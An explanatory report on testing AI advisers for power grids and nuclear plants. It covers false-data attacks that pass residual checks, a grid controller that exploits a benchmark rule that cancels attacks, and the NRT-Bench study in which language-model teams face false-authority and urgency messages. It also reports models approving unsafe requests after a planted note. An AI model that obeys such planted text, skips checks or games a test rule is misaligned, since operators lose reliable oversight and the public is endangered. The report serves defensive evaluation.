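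None of these percentages would carry over to a national grid. A model of the German transmission grid has about 3,000 buses, which gives an attacker more targets but the operator more readings to compare. A real control room would probably reject a reading of zero on a busy line before it reached the software. Thirty-five runs is also a small sample. The reward lost per 1,000 steps in temporary declines rose and fell erratically as random faults became more frequent, which suggests chance had a large effect.

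The study is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project has since defined a test protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks in each field.

### A rule that cancelled attacks

The project's 2026 challenge used a larger Grid2Op network, with 118 buses and 186 lines, and a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that kept the network running for a full week in 189 of the 208 final scenarios (91%). It uses optimisation to find promising actions, simulates what each would do over the next ten minutes and picks the best. In 99% of cases, it decided in less than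 0.8 seconds.

The controller has no learned components. The researchers tried some in earlier versions and found no measurable benefit. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says that learning-based methods still fail in a significant share of scenarios, though the evidence it cites for this is from 2022.

The controller succeeds partly because of a rule of the challenge. The opponent can attack 22 lines, divided among three regions. If any of these lines in a region is already out of service when an attack is due, the simulator cancels the attack. The controller therefore tries to keep one chosen line disconnected in each region. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclosed this and measured its effect in 764 practice scenarios.

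| Controller | Attacks carried out | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 706 |
| Same controller, without opening the chosen lines | 2,378 | 679 |
| Does nothing | 1,226 | 152 |
| Only reconnects lines | 3,513 | 92 |

A storm or a saboteur would not stop just because one line was already out. Each open line also leaves fewer routes for power, so the same policy could make a real grid more vulnerable. The last two rows show the same distortion. Reconnecting a line normally gives a grid more spare capacity, but in this benchmark it did worse than doing nothing because it exposed the region to attack again.

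The trick accounts for only a modest part of the result. Without it, the controller faced 38 times as many attacks but still completed 89% of the practice scenarios, compared with 92% with it. A similar loss in the final test would have meant completing about seven fewer of the 208 scenarios. But neither figure shows how the full controller would perform against an opponent that responded to an open line by attacking another one.

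Testers can look for this kind of dependence by changing one simulator rule at a time and rerunning the same controller. In this case, they could let the opponent attack any line that is still in service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also propose opponents that adapt their timing and targets to cause the most disruption.

The challenge's overall score is also hard to interpret because it combines operating costs, including the cost of blackouts, with the use of renewable energy, weighted at 80% and 20%. The controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase and scored 72.9, then completed 189 in the final phase but scored only 64.4. The researchers have not found out why. An operator who saw only the two scores might think the controller had become less able to prevent blackouts, even though it had completed more scenarios.

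### False readings that agree with each other

Control rooms already check their measurements before using them. Operators have more meters than they strictly need, so software can estimate the state of the grid that best fits all the readings and then see how far each reading is from that estimate. The differences are called residuals. If σᵢ is the normal error of meter i, the usual check adds up

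r = Σ (reading i − value expected from the estimate)² / σᵢ²

and raises an alarm when r is too large to be plausible as ordinary measurement error.

Suppose two meters measure the flow on the same line, each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 MW. The best estimate is their average. With two meters and one unknown quantity, an alarm threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

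| Readings | Estimate | r | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 MW, both genuine | 100.5 MW | 0.5 | No |
| 105 and 101 MW, first shifted by 5 | 103 MW | 8 | Yes |
| 105 and 106 MW, both shifted by 5 | 105.5 MW | 0.5 | No |

When an attacker shifts both meters' readings by 5 MW, the estimate is wrong by 5 MW, but r is the same as for genuine readings because the check tests whether the readings agree with one another, and the shifted readings still do.

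The same argument applies to a whole grid. In the simplified linear version, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the state determines the readings, and e is measurement error. If x̂ is the estimated state and someone adds Hc to the readings, the estimate becomes x̂ + c. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that the residuals are then

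(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what they were before.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the limit also holds for real grids, which are not linear. False readings look normal in a residual-based check if a physically possible state of the grid could have produced them. In simulations of networks with 14 to 200 buses, such data passed about as often as genuine data. A detector trained on normal readings did no better than the standard check. The attack is harder when the attacker can reach only some of the meters, and below a certain number of meters the false data pass much less often.

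A meter that the attacker can't alter will disagree with the falsified ones. Suppose a third meter on the line still reads 100 MW while the other two read 105 and 106. The estimate is 103.7 MW and r is 20.7, far above the alarm threshold of 5.99 for three meters. The alarm doesn't reveal which meters are wrong. The genuine reading is the furthest from the estimate, so software that automatically discards the worst outlier would remove the only correct one. Operators need to know which meters are best protected and give those more weight when readings conflict.

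The extra meter also has to be independent in practice, because an attacker can shift all three readings if they travel through the same compromised equipment. Protecting every meter would be expensive, but *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) describes research into which sensors to protect to make false data detectable.

In decision support, false readings can also defeat later safeguards. If the software recommends a switching plan based on a false estimate, and a simulator then tests the plan on the same estimate, the plan can pass and still overload a real line.

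### Replaying past days

Developers can test a tool on records of past days before it reaches a control room. These records contain the real network and its awkward combinations of weather, demand and maintenance. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports such a test with the German transmission operators. An optimisation program processed 71 past days, hour by hour, and found a mathematically feasible topology every time. Simulated redispatch fell by about 7%.

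The simulated saving was measured against a solution that left topology out of the optimisation. Operators already switch lines on their own initiative, so the saving compared with what they actually did could be smaller. They said some recommendations might not be worth the effort, for example because someone would have to coordinate with power plant staff. The simulated saving did not include that work.

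Tests on past days also need to include some days when the forecast was wrong. As in tests of demand models, operators should give the tool the forecast available at the time. They should then check whether its plan would have worked with the demand and wind that followed.

### Checking each recommendation against physics

Many tools speed up their search by using a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which ignores energy losses and changes in voltage. A plan that looks safe in this calculation may fail in the full one, called AC power flow. Westerbeck and colleagues' tool tries hundreds of thousands of topologies in three minutes, then checks the most promising with the full calculation, simulating the failure of each important component in turn.

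On one of the two test grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the full calculation, so without this second check operators would have received mostly bad advice. About a quarter failed because the full calculation showed no improvement or more overloaded lines, although the simplified one had shown a benefit. In many other cases the full calculation found no solution, which the researchers think often indicates a voltage collapse.

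The plans that passed were still useful. On that grid, the best one reduced the total overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another reached 918 MW with only the two disconnections. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13 MW difference is barely larger than a typical forecast error and every extra switching action adds risk. These figures come from a single moment on one past day, and the researchers warn that other moments give very different results.

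The check leaves out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles after a sudden disturbance). Operators have to study these themselves when necessary, and they have little time. Belgian planners try to settle on a topology in under 30 minutes, and their German counterparts take about 45, so the software has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for review. NESO, Britain's system operator, considers the full calculation in existing tools still too slow for planning within the day. Planners at two European operators are evaluating the tool from Westerbeck and colleagues.

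Some of operators' objections to a proposed topology come from experience and don't appear in power-flow calculations. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers showed operators proposed topologies and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software. These rules make later recommendations more practical, but they could also exclude a good plan just because it is unfamiliar. Developers should therefore record the reason for each rule and review it.

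### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions has gone through several of these steps and is in use in TenneT's control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes its first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where many solar parks want to connect. Each evening, the tool uses TenneT's own grid models and forecasts to search for switching plans for the next day. It selects about 20 to 30 and tests them with a full power-flow calculation in the commercial simulator that operators use for their other work. The operators then compare the plans by how heavily they load the lines and how much switching they require. According to the developers, the plans are significantly better than both leaving the topology unchanged and using the strategies that operators already knew.

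*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool with all eight of the senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Task success averaged 90 out of 100, and nobody failed a task, though four operators needed some help. Trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three operators also rated the tool's usability, at 92, and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had picked two of those three because they had done especially well on the tasks.

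The trial shows that operators can use the tool, but not that it improves their decisions, because the trial had no comparison group and did not measure overloads or costs. The researchers also note that it included no case in which the tool gave poorer advice, so it can't show whether operators would detect a bad plan or follow it through automation bias. The clinical experiments measured automation bias by planting errors. TenneT could do the same in a training session by including a few plans with a hidden flaw, such as one that relies on a line due for maintenance.

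An older American method would supply some of the missing measures. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which an operator solved simulated grid problems with a neural network's advice. The researchers recorded how long the solution took, how many changes it required and how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards, along with the operator's heart rate and opinions. Only one operator took part, so the test didn't show whether such advice helps, but the same measures would work in a larger trial that compared operators with and without a tool.

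Conditions in the control room can also make a good plan obsolete. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on observation at TenneT, describes how operators have to search several separate systems for a remedy under time pressure when the actual situation differs from the forecast. A trial with calm sessions and correct forecasts doesn't test how operators would use the tool in those conditions.

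### Shadow running

In shadow running, the grid's version of a hospital's silent trial, the software runs but operators don't see its output. This can reveal missing data, late results and plans that rely on out-of-service equipment. In the sepsis trials, hospitals could see whether a patient developed sepsis after a hidden warning, but nobody can see what a hidden switching plan would have done, because the operators did something else. Analysts have to simulate the plan using actual demand and generation, so the result depends partly on the simulator.

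Shadow running takes a long time to establish that dangerous advice is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, an operator would need about 3,000 independent plans without a failure. A tool that produces one plan a day would take more than eight years to reach that number, and plans for consecutive days are seldom independent. Shadow running therefore can't replace replaying past days, testing with deliberate faults, and checking every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

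Over such a period, new lines, solar parks and software updates would also change what is being tested. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026), which deals with congestion forecasts, warns that a single test on a limited set of inputs is not enough for machine-learning models. An operator could keep a fixed set of difficult past days, add each new failure to it, and rerun the whole set whenever the grid model or the software changes.

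*Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes formal criteria for moving from requirements to offline development and then to supervised operation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers still had to quantify the uncertainty, robustness and reliability of GridOptions. They want it to prove reliable and robust as an adviser before anyone considers letting it share control with the operators.

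## Language models as operators in a simulated nuclear control room

In the grid experiments, attackers falsified numbers. Advisers built on language models also read text, such as work requests and maintenance notices, so an attacker can try to persuade them with a message. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by having teams of language models run a simulated nuclear power plant under attack. The researchers chose a nuclear plant because its operating practice is well documented and engineers have already defined which conditions are unsafe.

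As in the Grid2Op tests, the software acts on its own decisions, so the results don't show whether staff would question bad advice.

### The team, the plant and the attacker

Five software agents operate the simulated plant. A senior reactor operator has final authority. A reactor operator controls the reactor side, a turbine operator controls the steam side, and an auxiliary operator does minor jobs around the plant. A safety technical advisor independently reviews the others' decisions. In each run, the same language model is used for all five roles.

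The simulated plant consists of 14 measurements, such as the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, along with alarms and 11 subsystems. Fixed rules update these at every time step. A session begins either at steady full power or in a scenario where cooling water soon starts to leak and the team has to respond.

Separate software decides how much authority each action needs, based on the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant. Minor actions take effect immediately, while major ones need approval from a simulated human, which is another set of fixed rules. The software always refuses certain actions, such as bypassing a safety system. An attacker therefore can't get a major action through just by persuading an agent to call it routine.

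Six critical safety functions determine whether the plant is safe.

| Safety function | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | The nuclear reaction stays under control |
| Core heat removal | Cooling water carries heat away from the fuel |
| Heat sink | The steam side can take up that heat |
| Coolant system integrity | The reactor's cooling circuit keeps its water and pressure |
| Containment integrity | The building around the reactor stays sealed |
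| Radioactivity control | Radioactive material stays inside |

Outside messages reach the team by four routes, each of which represents a different kind of attacker:

- an outsider who sends regulatory notices, public inquiries or work requests;
- someone who pretends to be a manager or a maintenance worker;
- a compromised supplier who sends technical advisories or draft procedures;
- a compromised software assistant that the operators consult.

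The attacker can send up to ten messages in a session and receives a short summary of the effect after each one. Lee and colleagues group the attacks into four families: false authority, false urgency, gradual escalation, and attempts to extract or exploit hidden information about the system. The attacker can't operate equipment, change the plant's readings or write to the agents' internal message system.

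### Measuring harm by the state of the plant

At every time step, the simulator calculates whether each safety function is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if a function is lost, which also ends the session.

Most tests of this kind instead use another language model to judge whether the text is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and text is a poor guide to consequences. An agent may agree to a dangerous request that the software then blocks, or refuse a request and still make a harmful adjustment two steps later. The same problem occurs in medical research. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that in *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant text in medical queries and documents, the share of successful attacks can differ substantially from the amount of clinical harm.

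The state of the plant is a more objective measure, but it doesn't count safety functions that are only degraded or harm that the simulator doesn't represent. It also can't show by itself that an attack caused the loss of a safety function. The plant had a leak in 94 of the 149 sessions used to compare the models, and a team could lose a safety function during a leak through its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues treat failures without an attacker as a separate category but report no rate for them. Running the same scenarios without hostile messages would show how many of the losses the attacks caused.

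### Four models and 149 recorded attacks

To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against each one. The reported rates of 8.7% to 12.1% correspond to 13 to 18 of the 149 sessions.

| Model | Sessions in which a safety function was lost | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 5% to 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 7% to 18% |
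| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 7% to 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 8% to 18% |

These results do not support any ranking of the four models. Even the two furthest apart, Gemma and Claude, differ by only five sessions. Both faced the same attacks, so a paired comparison can be made using only the sessions in which exactly one of them failed. According to the published counts, both failed in at most six sessions. If they both failed in six, Gemma alone failed in 12 others and Claude alone in seven, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 1,300 sessions per model.

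All four rates are high for a plant, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. If sessions were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

All four models never failed in the same session, although at least one failed in 50 of the 149 sessions (34%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities hardly overlap. But each model fails in only about one session in ten, so there would be little overlap even if the failures were unrelated. The last column below shows the numbers to expect in that case.

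| Models defeated by the session | Sessions observed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The observed overlap is close to what chance would produce, and if anything slightly greater, so it is weak evidence that each model has distinctive weaknesses. Success rates for particular kinds of attack seem more specific to each model, but they are based on very few cases. For example, false authority worked against GPT-5.4 mini in seven of 31 sessions and against Qwen3.5 in two of 31.

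It would still be useful if the models failed independently. Lee and colleagues point out that a panel of all four models, in which any member could veto an action, would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. They call this an upper bound, since nobody built the panel and a real attacker could adapt to it. Zero failures in 149 sessions is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Each extra member with a veto could also wrongly block a necessary action, such as the emergency cooling that the team has to authorise during a leak.

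### New attacks reversed the order

In another experiment, the attacker generated new messages for each team and could react to the team's actions. Over 574 sessions per model, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was twice as high as in the replay for GPT and four times as high for Claude, which is now clearly the more vulnerable of the two.

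A recorded attacker sends the same messages even when the team responds differently, which probably explains part of the gap. The replay set also left out short sessions and those with ambiguous results, so the two experiments used different mixes of attacks. The replay is useful for comparing models on identical messages, but a low failure rate in it is not evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who adapts.

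### Defences that depend on the model

The second experiment also tested the defences. Ten optional guardrails check, for example, the sender's signature, whether a second agent has agreed to a major action, and whether the team has cited a procedure. Lee and colleagues ran the sessions with all ten on or all ten off, and with or without the safety advisor. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in two of these settings, with each figure based on about 72 sessions.

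| Setting | Model | Without advisor | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation, all guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Steady operation, all guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Leak, no guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini | 23.6% | 40.3% |
| Leak, no guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 33.3% |

In steady operation, the advisor seemed to protect GPT and harm Claude, and during the leak it seemed to do the reverse. GPT's fall from 15 successful attacks to one in steady operation is far too large to be chance, but Claude's rise from 24 to 31 could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that the advisor's effect in steady operation differed between the two models, but not that it made Claude less safe. The leak results are less certain, because a few large differences are likely to appear by chance among so many comparisons. Each model also ran with only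 one random seed, and Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest effects.

The difference may come from the advisor, which is itself a language model. In the logs, Claude as advisor approved many false-authority requests that GPT rejected.

The guardrails showed a similar but weaker pattern. Averaged over all settings, turning them on reduced the rate of successful attacks from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT. For Claude the rate went from 36.4% to 38.5%, a change that chance could easily explain. Lee and colleagues think the guardrails work only when agents state their actions in a recognisable form, and that Claude more often wrote harmful turns as ordinary prose. A supplier that has tested a guardrail with one model therefore can't promise the same protection with another.

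### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated plant is a simplified set of rules, so the results apply to how agents handle hostile messages, not to how a reactor behaves. The experiments covered only two of the benchmark's four starting scenarios and used small models that developers have since replaced.

The rule-based approval always gives the same answer to the same request. A human supervisor might notice that a request makes no sense, or might approve it without checking at the end of a night shift, so the simulation could overstate or understate the danger. Testers could find out which by running such attacks in a training simulator with real operators, as the clinical researchers did with planted errors. The safety argument for a real plant would need such evidence.

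The attacker may also have been weak by current standards. Lee and colleagues generated the messages with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and excluded any attack that bypassed the four routes, such as breaking into the control console. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. However, their safeguards were off, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no defenders were watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testers should therefore consider attackers who get inside the network and alter the readings, as well as those who send messages.

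### When every checker reads the same false data

A panel of models gives little protection when all its members read the same false data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) makes this argument about power grids, where developers increasingly have an AI agent propose an action and a separate program check it. A grid simulator can pass a dangerous switching plan if it uses the same false estimate as the agent that proposed the plan.

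Suppose that each of four checkers wrongly approves a dangerous action with probability p, independently of the others, and that with probability c their shared data are corrupted in a way that fools them all. Then

chance that all four approve = c + (1 − c) × p⁴

If p is 10% and the data are sound, all four approve one dangerous action in 10,000. If c is 1%, they approve about one in 100. Adding more checkers barely lowers that rate, because the shared data cause nearly all the failures.

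In Xia's simulation of a local grid with many solar installations, an agent asked to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage, and a checker calculated whether the voltage would stay within its limit. Both relied on the same estimate of grid conditions. When an attacker falsified the data from the solar installations, a checker with the standard test for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

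An independent checker did much better. It read customers' electricity meters at the four points where the request would raise the voltage most, and it approved a request only if, at each point,

metered voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Suppose the voltage limit is 1.050 times the normal level. False data put the voltage at 1.030, and the requested change would add 0.015. The agent and the ordinary checker both calculate 1.045 and approve the request. The independent checker uses a local meter, which reads 1.042, so it calculates 1.057 and refuses the request because the result is over the limit.

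With this rule and a small trial step before the full change, the share of unsafe requests approved fell to 3.1%. The checker also rejected 22% of safe requests, though all the requests in the test were deliberately close to the limit.

The checker caught more unsafe requests when it used the independent readings directly. When Xia instead added the same four meters to the general estimate of grid conditions, the false data outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, the checker approved 32% of unsafe requests using the combined estimate and 8% using the direct check.

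The 3.1% figure also came from attacks designed against the ordinary checker. An attack designed against the independent checker got 87% of unsafe requests through by distorting the predicted rise, which still depended on data from the solar installations. Xia then based the prediction on the operator's own settings, and the best remaining attack succeeded 20% of the time. Every input to a check, including the inputs to its predictions, therefore has to be independent of the data under suspicion.

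Language models sometimes look for independent evidence without being told to. Xia gave three Claude models access to the meters, and the models read them in at least 89% of cases. None of the 174 unsafe requests with falsified data led to a violation. But when the attacker also planted a note that discouraged checking, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. A compulsory check outside the agents prevented all three violations.

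Planted text can mislead a whole team of medical agents in the same way. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one misleading passage to the patient information in medical exam questions. The passage switched 61% of previously correct answers to the attacker's choice for a team of agents built on Llama 3.3, and 52% for the same model working alone. With another model, Qwen3.8, teams did slightly better than the single model. Discussion didn't reliably help because every agent had read the passage. But a model that had followed the passage usually rejected it when asked to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results. A false test result would be harder to catch this way because the check relies on test results.

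### What to retest after a change

A new model needs the full set of tests. Of the 50 sessions that defeated at least one model in the replay, 37 defeated only one, so a new model that withstands the attacks that worked on its predecessor may still fail against others. The operator should replay the stored attacks, generate new ones against the new model, and run the same scenarios with no attacker. Each session needs more than one run, as with the ordering agents in supply chains. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require notice before any update, or the operator may not know that the model needs retesting.

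Changing the model's instructions (its prompt) to make it safer can have unintended effects. Xia added a checking procedure to the instructions and tested the models on a grid whose records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three live wires). Among 23 unsafe requests, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Claude Opus 5.5. These numbers are too small to show a real effect in either direction, so an operator would need to test many more cases, including ordinary ones without an attack.

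When the model gets a new tool or data source, the operator should list everything the adviser and each checker rely on. Testers can then falsify one source at a time and count how often the adviser and the checkers are wrong together. These tests should include ordinary mistakes in the records. In Xia's phase-error tests, the independent checker still approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meter readings depended on the same faulty records.

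A new or altered defence needs testing with the exact model it will protect, in normal operation and in emergencies, with the defence on and off in each. The attackers in these tests should know how the defence works. Testers also have to count the legitimate actions it blocks or delays.

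## Safety cases for AI on nuclear sites

On British nuclear sites, a safety case for an AI component has to argue from test results that the component is acceptable in a particular plant. British law mostly sets goals and lets site operators choose how to meet them, but operators must show that they have reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. This approach leaves room for new technology, but operators who want to use AI have few accepted examples to follow.

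The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote in April 2024 that nobody had yet used AI for critical safety or security functions in Britain's civil nuclear industry. It has run regulatory sandboxes to work out what an acceptable argument might look like. In these, regulators and companies discuss a proposed use of AI without making any licensing decision.

### The parts of a safety case

Take a robot arm that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box.

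- The claim is the statement that has to be true, such as "the arm will not break the box".
- The context is the equipment, people and operating conditions that the claim covers.
- The argument explains why smaller claims, such as "the walls can withstand the arm's full force", would together make the main claim true.
- The evidence supports the smaller claims. It includes calculations, test results and operating records.
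- The doubts are reasons why the claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate. For example, the arm may not have been holding a tool when engineers tested the walls.

### The 2023 sandbox

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the first exercise, which examined two uses of AI. The first was software that helps decide where to inspect a plant's structures for defects. It could either recommend places to inspect or decide which places need no inspection. Human inspectors supported by modelling have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The second use was a robotic glovebox, a sealed box in which robot arms would replace technicians' gloved hands. The AI would either stop a remote operator from making dangerous movements or control the arms itself.

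Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote a mock safety case for the participants to discuss. Its main claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Three smaller claims supported it: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will still meet them in the future. The argument also needed to claim that meeting the requirements is enough to make the system acceptable. Otherwise, a system could pass every test and still be dangerous because nobody had written down an important requirement.

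The participants did not think anyone could yet give a reliability figure for an AI component, and they feared that such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI's probability of failure is 1 and showing that the rest of the system prevents harm. For an autonomous glovebox, they proposed a container strong enough to withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault, so that its safety would not depend on why the AI had moved an arm into the wall.

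Inspection software has no such wall, so the participants tied its role to how important the equipment was to safety. For parts with little safety significance, machine learning could inform automated processes. For more important parts, it could help adjust safety margins if engineers treated the uncertainty cautiously. For the most important ones, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument.

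The participants also wanted companies to introduce AI in stages, first as an adviser on equipment with no safety significance. They recommended freezing the model before use, because a system that keeps learning would probably be impossible to justify for any safety task. If a company moves a model to a new phase of operation, it should assume the old training data are inadequate until it can show otherwise.

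Some of the evidence needed for a safety case did not exist. The participants found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, testing and maintaining AI systems. They also thought it might be impossible to determine a system's overall uncertainty, which would leave engineers unable to tell how cautious its output was.

### Principles from three countries

The work fed into *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The paper classifies AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. If the AI advises on a matter where failure could do serious harm, people have time to check its output, but an unnoticed error could still be dangerous. If it acts independently on such a matter, people may not have time to check,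 so other systems have to contain its failures.

A tool with no safety function can also affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and make its protection systems act more often than they should.

The regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI. Where a company does use AI, they suggest adding simple devices that stop the AI's unknown failures from causing harm, and several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. They state that there is no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. The paper is not formal guidance, and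 approval of a system in one country would not bind the other two.

### Weld radiographs and radioactive waste

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second exercise, which ended in March 2026 and used more detailed proposals from four companies. One proposal was for AI to examine radiographs of welds for defects such as pores. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found an unacceptable defect, but only a sample of the images it cleared.

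The target was the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting such defects, shown with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, finding 29 defects out of 29 would be enough. But a system that only just met the target would miss one defect in ten, and those welds would go into the group that people rarely check. The developers also trained and tested the models only on images with defects. Such a test can't show how often the AI would reject a sound weld, so a program that rejected every weld would get a perfect score. Even images with defects are scarce, because manufacturers make few bad welds.

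Another proposal was to use AI to pick out items of intermediate-level radioactive waste from less radioactive waste. The AI detected about 80% of these items, while the existing manual process sent no waste to the wrong place. A gamma detector that uses no AI would check the items the AI had picked out. As described, this check would catch items the AI had picked out wrongly but not items it had missed. To match the manual process, the company would have to scan the remaining waste too or find another way to catch the missed items.

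A third tool would use video of falling drops to measure how runny radioactive sludge is and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. Its developers had not yet created the training data.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it has not approved them. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will make any future decision (ONR, 2026). ONR also listed problems the companies would have to solve. There is little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives, suppliers may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property, and companies need a way to decide how much retesting each change requires.

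### AMLAS, stage by stage

The participants in the second sandbox also studied AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

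Here is how the stages might apply to a hypothetical AI that monitors a cooling-water pump at a nuclear plant and advises engineers when the pump's bearings need inspection.

1. **Scoping.** The team starts with the hazards of the whole plant and works out how the AI could contribute to them. It then gives the AI a safety requirement in ordinary terms, such as "warn engineers early enough to replace a worn bearing before it fails". Other equipment or human checks can reduce what the AI has to achieve, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
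2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into something it can test. It might require the AI to detect 90% of worn bearings at least 14 days before failure, with at most two false warnings per pump per year.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what the data must cover, collects the data and checks them. The pump data should include every operating speed, all seasons and enough real bearing failures. Records from one pump should not appear in both the training and the test data, or the model may learn to recognise the pump instead of the wear.
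4. **Model learning.** Developers build the model, test it and justify their choices. They might prefer a slightly less accurate model if engineers can understand why it gives a warning.
5. **Verification.** The team checks the finished model against the requirements from stage 2, using data that played no part in its development. It should report results for each speed range and bearing type, not just the average.
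6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the plant's sensors and displays and tests the combination. It might disconnect a sensor to see whether the software reports a fault or keeps showing that the bearing is healthy.

The full method has 17 activities. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

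AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the whole system's safety requirements as given. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* introduces a companion method, SACE, for building the wider safety case that includes the AMLAS argument. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it isn't a complete method for an adviser built on a language model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, proposes a whole-system approach that includes general-purpose AI.

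### A short safety case for the pump adviser

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, gives three ways to justify an AI component. A company can show that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI reduces greater risks than it creates. The safety case for the pump adviser relies mainly on other parts of the system to prevent harm.

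| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using the adviser does not make it more likely that a worn bearing will interrupt cooling |
| Context | One type of pump, running at 60% to 100% of full speed, with recently calibrated sensors. The adviser can bring an inspection forward but can't postpone or cancel one |
| Argument | If the adviser misses a worn bearing, the normal inspections continue. A separate vibration switch also starts a standby pump before the bearing fails |
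| Evidence | Results on pumps left out of training, a silent trial, tests of the switch with the adviser turned off, and a staff exercise with planted errors |
| Doubts | Engineers may ignore a noisy bearing because the adviser has given no warning. Needless inspections may damage the pump. The adviser and the switch may depend on the same faulty sensor |

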